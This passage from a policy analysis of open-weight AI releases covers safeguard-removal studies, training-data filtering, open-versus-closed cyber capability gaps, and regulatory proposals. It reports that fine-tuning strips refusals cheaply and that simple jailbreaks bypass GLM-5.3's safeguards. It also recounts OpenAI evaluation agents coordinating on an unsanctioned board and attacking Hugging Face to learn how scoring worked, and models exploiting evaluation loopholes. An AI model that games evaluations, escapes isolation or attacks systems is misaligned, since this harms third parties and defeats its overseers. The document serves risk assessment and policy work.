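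In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal benchmarks and did worse on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. In cybersecurity, training on 264 competition puzzles improved the model's score only slightly, within the margin of error, and the model stayed below o3. Every model failed completely in the simulated networks unless the testers gave it hints.

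An internal safety group at OpenAI reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either area. The results contributed to the decision to publish.

Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same extra training as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But they also used fairly small sets of training data and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. The study is therefore better evidence that gpt-oss added little to what was already available than it is of how dangerous gpt-oss could become.

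CFG objects that the comparison rests on a "moving target" and that OpenAI made the decision without external oversight. SecureBio, an outside group, helped with the measurements, which answers a small part of the second objection, but no outsider could have stopped the release. The first objection is stronger, and Wallace and colleagues partly concede it. They recommend weighing a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk, to guard against the gradual build-up discussed in the last section. CFG adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable tests.

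The cybersecurity results also became outdated quickly. They describe models from August 2025, and less than a year later OpenAI's models had hacked into Hugging Face.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also try to limit what the most dangerous modified version of its model could do. If a model has never learned how to do something dangerous, an attacker who removes its refusals gains much less.

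For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on a full set of documents and others on a filtered set. In the main training stage, the stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents, all of which contained terms associated with dual-use biology. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training and did not noticeably reduce the models' general knowledge.

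The researchers then trained the finished models on the kind of text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one update to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models still resisted learning it, and did so for more than ten times as long as models protected only by safeguards added after training. Harmless further training quickly undid those later safeguards but did not give the filtered models the missing biology knowledge.

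O'Brien and colleagues used questions about published biology as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. A model could beat chance on the original benchmark without knowing any biology, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, when guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore had to build stricter versions. Even a well-made quiz cannot show whether a model could guide someone through months of laboratory work.

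More careful filtering would also not stop a model from using text it is given. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it used the passage nearly as well as an ordinary model did. One additional safeguard prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find such a passage could read it without a model. However, a model may still help a novice understand and combine what they find.

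In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They trained small models, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about a 30th of the computing power.

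Rathi and Radford then measured how much further training would restore the lost knowledge completely. The largest model needed 13 times as much text as a model treated with a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to make a finished model forget. Reporting the amount of training needed is useful because it avoids implying that recovery is impossible. However, larger models needed less further training relative to their original training, and nobody can safely extend this trend to models hundreds of times larger.

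OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered the training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, and found no clear difference in biology. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work but that its success may depend heavily on how a developer does it. Halving a dataset is a far milder step than removing a subject, so the result does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but it does mean that a developer's claim to have filtered its data is weak evidence until someone tests the model.

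Other researchers are trying to improve on filtering, which depends on labelling the data correctly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to direct what a model learns about a subject into designated parameters during training, so that the developer can remove those parameters before release. The method is meant to work even when some documents are unlabelled. *DETER* (2026) also changes the original training, and aims to increase the amount of later training an attacker would need.

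All of these methods suit biology better than cybersecurity. A model can write good software without knowing much virology, but the knowledge that helps an attacker find a flaw in a program also helps the program's owner fix it. Casper and colleagues treat filtering such closely linked abilities as an open question.

### Safeguards built to survive modification

Most work on protecting open models has left the dangerous knowledge in the model and tried to make refusals harder to remove. Two studies from 2026 tested many of these safeguards and found that they worked poorly.

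In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested what happens if an attacker keeps training the model. They applied six safeguards to four models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, then trained each protected model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, in three settings of increasing strength. A separate model scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for a harmful request.

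In all 72 runs, the protected model ended up more harmful than at release, by 0.372 on average. The safeguards made almost no difference in the strongest setting on Meta's Llama 3.1, where the six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the unprotected one finished at 0.528.

The one partial exception was a safeguard called VAA, which kept a model named Zephyr below 0.07 throughout. But the protected Zephyr was much weaker from the start, scoring 0.425 on tests of general ability against 0.664 for the ordinary version. Zloczower and colleagues also decline to predict whether VAA would survive a longer attack, consistent with their main lesson that resistance at one training budget is not evidence of resistance at a larger one.

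In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also varied the type of modification. They tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with published safeguards built in, against nine types. They tried 40 configurations for each pairing and counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test, because a damaged model may comply with every harmful request and still be useless. They were able to push all 21 models above 0.74 on the same 0-to-1 scale. The safeguard that most reduced the worst result also cut the model's score on the general test from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack.

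Hossain and colleagues also showed that a weak test can make a safeguard look more effective than it is. Against a deliberately limited attack, one carefully adjusted safeguard cut a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, no version of the safeguard kept the score below 0.82. A developer who had run only the limited test could have honestly reported a success. Similarly, according to Casper and colleagues, designers of safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers have usually needed no more than several hundred steps to defeat them. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to run the test.

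Both studies tested whether a model would refuse, not whether it lacked knowledge, so their findings are not evidence against filtering. Most of the models were also small, but Hossain and colleagues found two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, about as easy to modify.

### How much modification is enough

Each of these results holds only for the amount of effort the researchers made, and a user with more money, skill or patience could go further.

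| Experiment | Effort tested | Capability measured | What a better-funded user might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | At least $1 million of computing | Biology questions and hacking exercises | More expert data and better tools |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 steps, 300 million tokens | Proxy knowledge of biological threats | Better data, longer training and supplied documents |
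| Rathi and Radford | Enough training to restore the lost knowledge | Prediction of medical text | Little, since the study measured the cost of full recovery |
| Zloczower and colleagues | 3,375 steps on 9,000 examples | Usefulness of harmful answers | Longer training on more varied data |
| Hossain and colleagues | 40 configurations of each type of modification | Usefulness of harmful answers, with general ability kept | More attempts |

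Each attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two advanced chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, that costs about $100, or roughly a ten-thousandth of the smallest budget that fits OpenAI's description. The most encouraging result for a safeguard therefore comes from one of the cheaper attacks. None of these experiments shows whether a filtered model would withstand an attacker like the one Wallace and colleagues imagined.

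O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good data may be the real obstacle. The proxy datasets and questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. Their explanation is plausible for biology, but they note that nobody yet understands well how the effort put into such data affects the result.

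How much resistance is enough also depends on who the attackers are. A safeguard that costs $50,000 to defeat would stop most teenagers but no government. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* says that current testing lacks a systematic way to describe potential attackers. Without such a description, a "passed" result is hard to interpret. A report would be more useful if it stated the skill, data and money the testers assumed attackers would have, as Wallace and colleagues did.

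### Why test a model whose safeguards will come off

One might object that testing is pointless if an open model's safeguards will not last, because a test of them can only produce false confidence. On this view, the developer might as well decide whether to publish on other grounds.

The objection is right about tests of refusals, which help predict what ordinary users will encounter but are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. It does not apply to tests of what the model can do once the refusals are gone. If the worst version that skilled testers can make is no better at biology than a search engine, losing the refusals matters little. If that version could guide a novice through a dangerous procedure, the developer learns this while it can still keep the weights private, offer a hosted service or train a new model on filtered data. Because safeguards are fragile, developers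 have reason to test models without them, and the results matter more to the decision to publish.

Failing such a test shows that a model can help with a dangerous task. Passing is weaker evidence that it cannot, because the testers may not have found the right approach. O'Brien and colleagues describe attacks like theirs as giving a lower bound on the worst that a model might do. A developer should therefore leave a margin between the worst result it obtains and the level it considers unacceptable, and the margin should be wider if the testers had little time or money.

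Cost is a more serious objection. OpenAI could afford to spend as much as the attacker it imagined, but a university laboratory could not. Cheaper tests exist, and a model much less capable than the best open ones needs less scrutiny. But a small developer with a very capable model may have no cheap substitute, and would then have to find a partner who could pay for the testing or keep the weights private.

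### Why a pass weakens with time

A test result describes a model as used with the techniques of a particular year, but people keep finding better tools, data and training methods for the same model. In the first version of Larkfield's calculation, an open release that had passed the 80% test had a benefit of 30 and an expected harm of 25. Suppose that after a year, better techniques make 1% of the models that were safe at release dangerous, and that each then causes harm for the remaining 12 months. Expected harm rises to about 37, which exceeds the benefit, so Larkfield should not have published. If Larkfield had hosted the model and withdrawn it within half a month of the change, expected harm would have risen only from about 0.5 to 1, against a benefit of 20.

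The host's advantage is that it can test a model again and act on the result. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. People were downloading the larger one more than 3 million times a month.

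Hosts need this second chance because tests before release have become less reliable for every kind of model. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. A host that monitors its service may notice that ability in use. A publisher of weights can only rerun its tests on its own copy with newer techniques. It should do so, because it could then warn defenders of a bad result and might stop the next release.

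## What can be observed after models are released

Publishing a model's weights makes its abilities easier to study but makes it harder to see how people use it. The resulting gaps in evidence can influence which models lawmakers worry about.

### How far open models trail on cyber tasks

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

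AISI measured how many months two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, lagged behind closed models by finding earlier closed models that performed about as well and comparing release dates. One set of tests had 70 short tasks, from some that a data analyst with little security knowledge could solve to eight that need deep expertise. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, while V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

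AISI also ran the models in simulated computer networks. In "The Last Ones", a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best even then. The upper figure of seven months therefore applies only to the leading open model. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

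AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length run in the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so the price of one Opus run would pay for about 71 runs of V4-Pro. Extra runs help a model with steps it manages occasionally, but not with steps it can never do. But the networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success in them does not mean that any model, open or closed, could break into a well-defended company.

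The estimate also gives the age of the closed models that open ones can now match, whereas a hospital's security team would want to know how soon an open model will match today's best closed one. *How far behind are open models?* raises a related problem. DeepSeek's R1 reached a level that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 4.3 months before, but it is unclear whether that was the gap when o1-preview came out or when R1 did. The difference matters most after a sudden advance. AISI saw one in April 2026, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but did not predict whether open models would repeat it.

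### Kimi K3 before its weights came out

Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

In testing, K3 was stronger than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models. In one test, the models had to write exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack, for 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome was running any code the attacker chooses on the target, which K3 never achieved and the leading models achieved for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step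 28.5 for the best American models.

K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models did so six and seven times. If K3 had a 10% chance of success each time, it would have about a 61% chance of succeeding at least once in nine independent attempts, roughly the closed models' success rate in a single attempt. The 10% is very rough because it comes from one successful run, and in a real network the failures might alert someone. Still, averages can make a model look safer than it would be if an attacker kept trying.

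UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have. This is the right way to compare what models can do, but it exaggerates how much more help an attacker would get from a hosted model than from an open one. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An open model that never refuses may be more useful to a criminal than a closed model that is six months ahead.

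The assessment came out while Moonshot could still have kept the weights private. But the testers called it preliminary, and K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests. They could have run more with the weights, but once those were public, no result could have prevented the release.

### GLM-5.3 and the conflicting estimates

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, appeared in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai deliberately trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known vulnerabilities. This was higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

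At the end of September, Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that GLM-5.3, like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without human help. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Fasano and colleagues also got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They acknowledged that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

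Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings, since it sells closed models and Z.ai gives away a competing one, but some of them have outside support. In a September 17 assessment quoted by Fasano and colleagues, CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular gave the model 13 simulated attacks. It refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. There is therefore independent evidence of GLM-5.3's strength and weak refusals, but the claim that Claude resisted the same attacks comes only from Anthropic. The bypass rates also matter less than they seem to, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

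Irregular also found that memorisation can inflate test scores. In separate tests, it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original code can detect what changed, but this would not help it find a flaw that was always there. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code this way, so scores for both open-weight and closed models may be unreliable, and the true gap between them could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

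Other estimates of the gap fall in a similar range but differ on GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on an index from the research group Epoch AI. CAISI had earlier found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, as AISI did on its short tasks. The Decoder reports an estimate from Lyptus Research, which rated models by how long a person would take to do the tasks the models can do.

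| Estimate | Open model | Basis of comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several cyber benchmarks combined | About 4 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models in general | 291 tasks, rated by human working time | 5.7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Building exploits | About 4 months, if it equals Mythos Preview |
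| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months |

Six or seven months before GLM-5.3's release was January or February 2026, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. If Barry is right about cyber ability as a whole, GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview. The two comparisons most likely disagree because they measure different things. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 for the kind of work on which Anthropic compared it, so it may match Mythos Preview on that work and be further behind elsewhere.

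Epoch AI found that the gap in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier put it at four to eight months, using other organisations' data. None of these figures covers biological weapons specifically. If the gap in cyber ability stays near half a year, a testing rule that applied only to hosts would usually cover a new ability when it first appeared, but not a few months later, when it reached a model that anyone can download.

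### What a host can see

Capability tests measure what a model can do, but an investigator needs records to learn what people ask it to do. Whether those records are available depends on where the model runs.

In August 2026, the evaluator METR showed how much investigators can learn from a developer's records. It examined the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had carried out during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Investigators could not have established the numbers, let alone the motive, from Hugging Face's records alone. If a stranger had run the same agents from downloaded weights on rented computers,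 Hugging Face might still have recorded the intrusion, but only the stranger would have had a record of the agents' reasoning.

These agents were working in OpenAI's own evaluation, so the case doesn't show how much a host knows about its customers. A host may keep fewer records of customers' requests than of its own tests, and it can only investigate what it notices. Hosts also largely decide what to tell the public. But they can start an investigation from accounts and payment details, as Anthropic did when it traced the mass copying of Claude's answers to thousands of fraudulent accounts.

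If another company hosts an open-weight model, that company has the records of its use, not the developer. For example, AISI tested Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models without using either developer's service, so its repeated attacks on simulated companies would not have appeared in the developers' logs. A real attacker could avoid the developer in the same way, and could avoid every host by running the model on a private computer.

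Some people choose open models because outsiders can't see how they use them, and many have good motives. One member of r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run models on their own machines, described using AI in therapy and needing to keep patients' information on a local computer. Running a model locally protects those patients' privacy, but it also hides misuse.

### How incident counts can mislead

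The number of incidents that the public hears about depends on how many occur and on how likely each is to be noticed and traced to a model:

known incidents = actual incidents × chance of detection and tracing

Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with hosted models and 400 with private copies of open ones. If investigators trace 40% of the first group, with the hosts' help, but only 5% of the second, they will link 40 attacks to hosted models and 20 to open ones. In this invented example, hosted models account for twice as many traced attacks even though criminals used open models four times as often.

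| | Hosted models | Private copies of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual attacks | 100 | 400 |
| Chance of detection and tracing | 40% | 5% |
| Known attacks | 40 | 20 |

An official who counted only known attacks could conclude that hosted models were twice as dangerous as open ones, even if criminals had used open models four times as often. Dividing each count by the chance of detection would correct the error, but nobody knows that chance for private copies of open models.

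Reporting laws can add to the distortion, because hosts learn of more incidents and so report more. Those reports then look like a reason for more rules on hosts. This may partly explain why the most alarming incidents of summer 2026 came from closed developers, though those developers also had the most capable models.

The bias can go either way. A host that fears bad publicity may keep quiet about an incident, and outside researchers can look for flaws in an open model without needing permission. Hosted models may also have more users, and so more incidents even if each use is equally risky. Dividing incidents by the number of users would help, but nobody can count the users of an open model, because one download may serve a whole company or never be run.

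A lack of known incidents is hard to interpret for the same reason. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had found no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. How much it weakens the case depends on how likely the public would be to learn of an attack. Suppose an official initially saw a 50% chance that someone had used GLM-5.3 in a serious attack. If there were an 80% chance that the public would learn of such an attack and the model's part in it, the lack of reports should lower the official's estimate to about 17%. With only a 10% chance of the public learning this, the estimate should fall only to about 47%.

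Lambert's observation is still useful, because a sharp rise in successful attacks of every kind would be noticeable even if nobody could name the models involved. Officials should therefore watch total losses as well as incident reports that mention AI. But a careful intrusion may go undiscovered for more than a month, and officials could not tell from a rise in total losses which release had caused it.

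### What model cards disclose

Model cards are another source of evidence. Developers usually publish one with an open release to describe the model and its limits. Chae and colleagues examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026.

| In the model's documentation | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 85.0% |
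| Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 21.2% |

About half of the models, 256, had documentation with at least one term related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. More popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. Documentation differed mainly by developer. Meta's and Google's cards had more safety terms, and those for Alibaba's Qwen models had fewer. According to Chae and colleagues, safety sections often give general warnings, such as that a model may produce harmful content, without explaining how anyone tested it or what went wrong.

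Use policies are also hard to enforce. Most of the models had permissive open-source licences, which grant broad rights and leave little legal room for a separate list of forbidden uses. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Even a developer with an enforceable policy would often have no practical way to find out who was breaking it.

The study relies on keywords, so it measures what model cards mention better than it measures how safe the models are. A card that names biological weapons may report a serious test or just contain a disclaimer. The most-downloaded models are also not necessarily the most capable. And because the sample contains no hosted models, it can't show that open developers disclose less than hosts do. The study does weaken the argument that open release already provides transparency and so justifies lighter rules,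 which is the idea behind the EU's documentation exemption. A quarter of these models had no safety-specific fields, and anyone who wants to know about their dangers has to run the tests again.

### Whether developers publish to avoid rules

It is hard to establish whether rules for hosts push developers towards open releases, and the closest thing to testimony comes from users. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) examines discussions on r/LocalLLaMA between March 2023 and January 2025. Some members thought that companies published weights partly to get ahead of lawmakers, "preemptively making any legislation against AI a lot harder", because enforcement becomes pointless once copies are widespread. Members also objected to the "kill switch" in California's SB 1047 as incompatible with open distribution, although the final bill limited that duty to copies the developer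 controlled. Others predicted that removing models from trusted sites would create a black market with less secure files.

Lee and colleagues started with 52,518 posts, sorted them by topic with software and then read the most-discussed posts on relevant topics. They report a final sample of 134 posts in one place and 124 in another. One researcher did all the coding, though the team discussed it regularly. The method is suited to identifying opinions in the forum, not measuring how common they are. Enthusiasts for open models wrote the posts, and the busiest threads may attract the strongest views. The main limitation is that the posts contain users' guesses about companies' motives. The same users also suggested commercial motives, such as giving away software to sell a related product.

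Neither study includes a company document or statement showing that a developer chose an open release to avoid legal duties, and neither tested whether developers changed their plans in response to a rule. The question remains open, since a company with that motive would have little reason to announce it.

The behaviour of some leading publishers fits poorly with the theory that developers release weights to avoid rules. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all offer hosted access as well as weights, so publishing does not free them from the duties of a host. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss to run more safety tests, which does not suggest an attempt to escape scrutiny. Avoidance is a more plausible motive for a developer that would otherwise have to build a hosted service from scratch, or for one facing a review that covers only closed models.

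The US testing framework could provide better evidence of avoidance. The evidence would be good if American developers with models near the framework's threshold switched to open releases while it exempted open models, then switched back when the exemption ended. It would be stronger if developers elsewhere did not do the same. The secrecy around the framework would make this hard to check.

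## Proposals for placing duties on open releases

Lawmakers who want to place duties on open releases can act before publication, while one company still controls the weights. After publication, they have to regulate the people who distribute, run or use the copies. Some proposals would instead encourage developers to publish.

| Proposal | Who must act | What they must do | How a state could enforce it |
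|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight risk framework | Developer | Test for the worst modified copy and suspend a release that crosses a red line | It can't, because the framework is voluntary |
| Staged release | Developer | Host the model first and learn from its use | Penalties for publishing early, if a law required the stages |
| Equal testing | Developer of any sufficiently capable model | Pass tests for dangerous capabilities | A ban on models that fail |
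| Platform duties | Sites that offer weights for download | Act on reports and remove banned models | Fines, or blocking the site |
| Cloud duties | Companies that rent out computers | Refuse certain models or customers | Licences and export penalties |
| Duties on businesses | Companies that serve open models | Add safeguards and answer for harm | Ordinary regulation and lawsuits |
| Possession offence | Everyone | Not make, keep or supply a banned tool | Prosecution |
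| Antitrust safe harbor | Developers that ask for it | Publish weights on a schedule, after independent evaluation | Loss of the legal protection |

### Three zones of risk

The November 2026 framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI (Tse et al.) has the most detailed rules for developers. It sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if someone modifies a copy for harmful purposes, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release until it has evaluated the model again.

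Open release makes the most difference in the yellow zone, because a host's identity checks and filters no longer apply once the weights are public. The framework also calls for developers to retest a model when they change how they release it, so a company that had tested a model for its own chatbot would have to test it again before publishing the weights. This would close the gap in the US testing framework for companies that host a model first and publish it later.

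The framework places little burden on harmless models because it covers only models near the frontier. Its main weakness, apart from being voluntary, is how developers assign models to zones. Tse and colleagues recommend one overall judgment based on the model's abilities, its likely misusers, the conditions of its use and society's defences. All four matter, but two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer eager to publish could probably find reasons to choose green. A law could reduce this problem by requiring developers to submit their reasons to a regulator before uploading the model.

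### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer might give a model first to vetted security partners, then to API customers, then to approved organisations that download the weights, and finally to everyone. A regulator could enforce the order fairly easily, because weights posted online would show that the developer had reached the last stage.

Delay is the main drawback for harmless models. A clinic that needs to keep patient records on its own computers can't use a model until the download stage, and the model can lose much of its value in a few months if competing models improve quickly.

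Approved downloads are also less reversible than they sound. If each organisation with a copy has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with 10 organisations and about 63% with 200. Approved downloads are therefore similar to hosting when a few auditors have the weights, but much closer to publication when hundreds of customers do.

Another weakness is that a sequence of stages does not determine which result should stop the release. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of good staging. Z.AI completed the stages and published the model, which the US government's testers described as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Publishing it may have been the right decision, but the staging alone is not evidence of that.

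### The same tests at the same capability

MacCarthy wants testing to depend on what a model can do, whether or not its developer publishes the weights. Developers would have to reduce the risks to acceptable levels, and the government would ban any model that failed. He would also require both foreign and domestic models to comply before they could enter the US market. The US framework would move in this direction if the White House made the extension that WIRED reported.

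Basing the test on capability removes the incentive to publish a model's weights to avoid testing. But regulators must separately choose the standard for passing. In the first version of Larkfield's calculation, the hosted service was worthwhile if the chance of danger was below 40%, and the open release only if it was below 1.25%. Applying the 40% limit to both would allow open releases that were far too risky, while applying the 1.25% limit to both would block useful hosted services. The reversibility principle therefore supports using the same trigger for testing but a stricter standard for open releases.

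Testers who examine only the safeguarded version of a model also learn little about what an attacker could do with it. MacCarthy mentions a researcher who asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its guardrails removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and received an answer. Testers would need to find out whether such an answer was correct and whether a novice could use it.

### Anthropic's position and its critics

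Anthropic, which has published no open-weight models, also supports equal testing. In the July 27 statement in which he denied wanting a ban, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for three measures:

- tighter controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China;
- action against the industrial-scale distillation of rivals' models;
- mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

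Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt from the tests. Amodei thinks open weights may carry more risk, but he wants to settle the question by testing. He does not explain what should happen to a model that fails the tests. He also disputes the claim in the July letter on open weights that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine could take years.

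Masnick (Techdirt, 2026) argues that Amodei opposes a ban while asking the government to remove the conditions that make good open-weight models possible. Masnick reasons that if tests can find a dangerous ability regardless of how the model acquired it, action against distillation adds nothing to safety and only holds back cheaper competitors.

This is a good objection to treating distillation as a cause of misuse. But Amodei opposes distillation mainly because it helps authoritarian governments build stronger models than their chips would otherwise allow. He makes clear that this concern would be the same if Chinese companies kept their weights private. Lawmakers can therefore accept his testing proposal without accepting his views on distillation.

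Masnick also warns that compulsory testing can become expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. Critics including David Sacks fear regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The exemption for weaker models addresses part of this criticism, but a small developer with a very capable model would still face a large bill. Governments could pay for the tests or run them. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, so government testing of an open model is possible.

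### What distribution platforms can do

For models that are already public, Tse and colleagues see distribution platforms and the companies that deploy models as the main places left to check users' identities and monitor use. Chae and colleagues suggest milder steps. Platforms could make people acknowledge safety information before downloading, let users report misuse, give well-documented models more prominence, and remove models that people repeatedly misuse. Acknowledgements might prevent some careless use, but a determined attacker would click through them.

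Removal is more powerful, although platforms would struggle to find every copy. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025.

The most reasonable duty for platforms is probably to remove the copies of a government-banned model that they know about and to investigate credible reports, much as California will require for image generators without watermarks. Suppose 500 of the two million models on a platform are banned copies. An automatic scanner that catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest would find 475 and also flag about 20,000 harmless models. Comparing each file's digital fingerprint with the banned file's would cause almost no false alarms, but even a tiny change to the weights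 would defeat this check.

It is still unclear who should pay if a platform fails to do this. War on the Rocks urges Congress to start extending software liability to the distribution of AI models, but leaves open whether platforms such as Hugging Face should have to run basic checks. Strict liability for every upload would give platforms a strong reason to delete unfamiliar models from small developers, whether or not the models were dangerous.

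### Cloud computers and export controls

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce risk after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Computing power is one candidate, because the largest models need many advanced chips, which a few companies rent out.

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts access to computing power. Data centres that use advanced chips need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule does not restrict the publication of model weights. It could slow a Chinese developer's work on its next model, but it does not affect copies of the developer's last model or prevent a criminal from another country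 from renting a few machines.

A cloud company could also have a duty to refuse to run a banned model. The company could easily do this for models in its own catalogue, but it would be harder when a customer rents a machine and loads the weights privately, since checking would mean inspecting the customer's files. Cloud duties also matter less as smaller models improve. Gomes points out that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run compressed models on home computers, where no cloud company can see them.

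### Businesses that serve open models

A regulator can treat a company that builds a product on downloaded weights like any other host, as China's Interim Measures already do. Gomes would add product liability for companies that deploy modified models, so that they pay for harm their changes cause.

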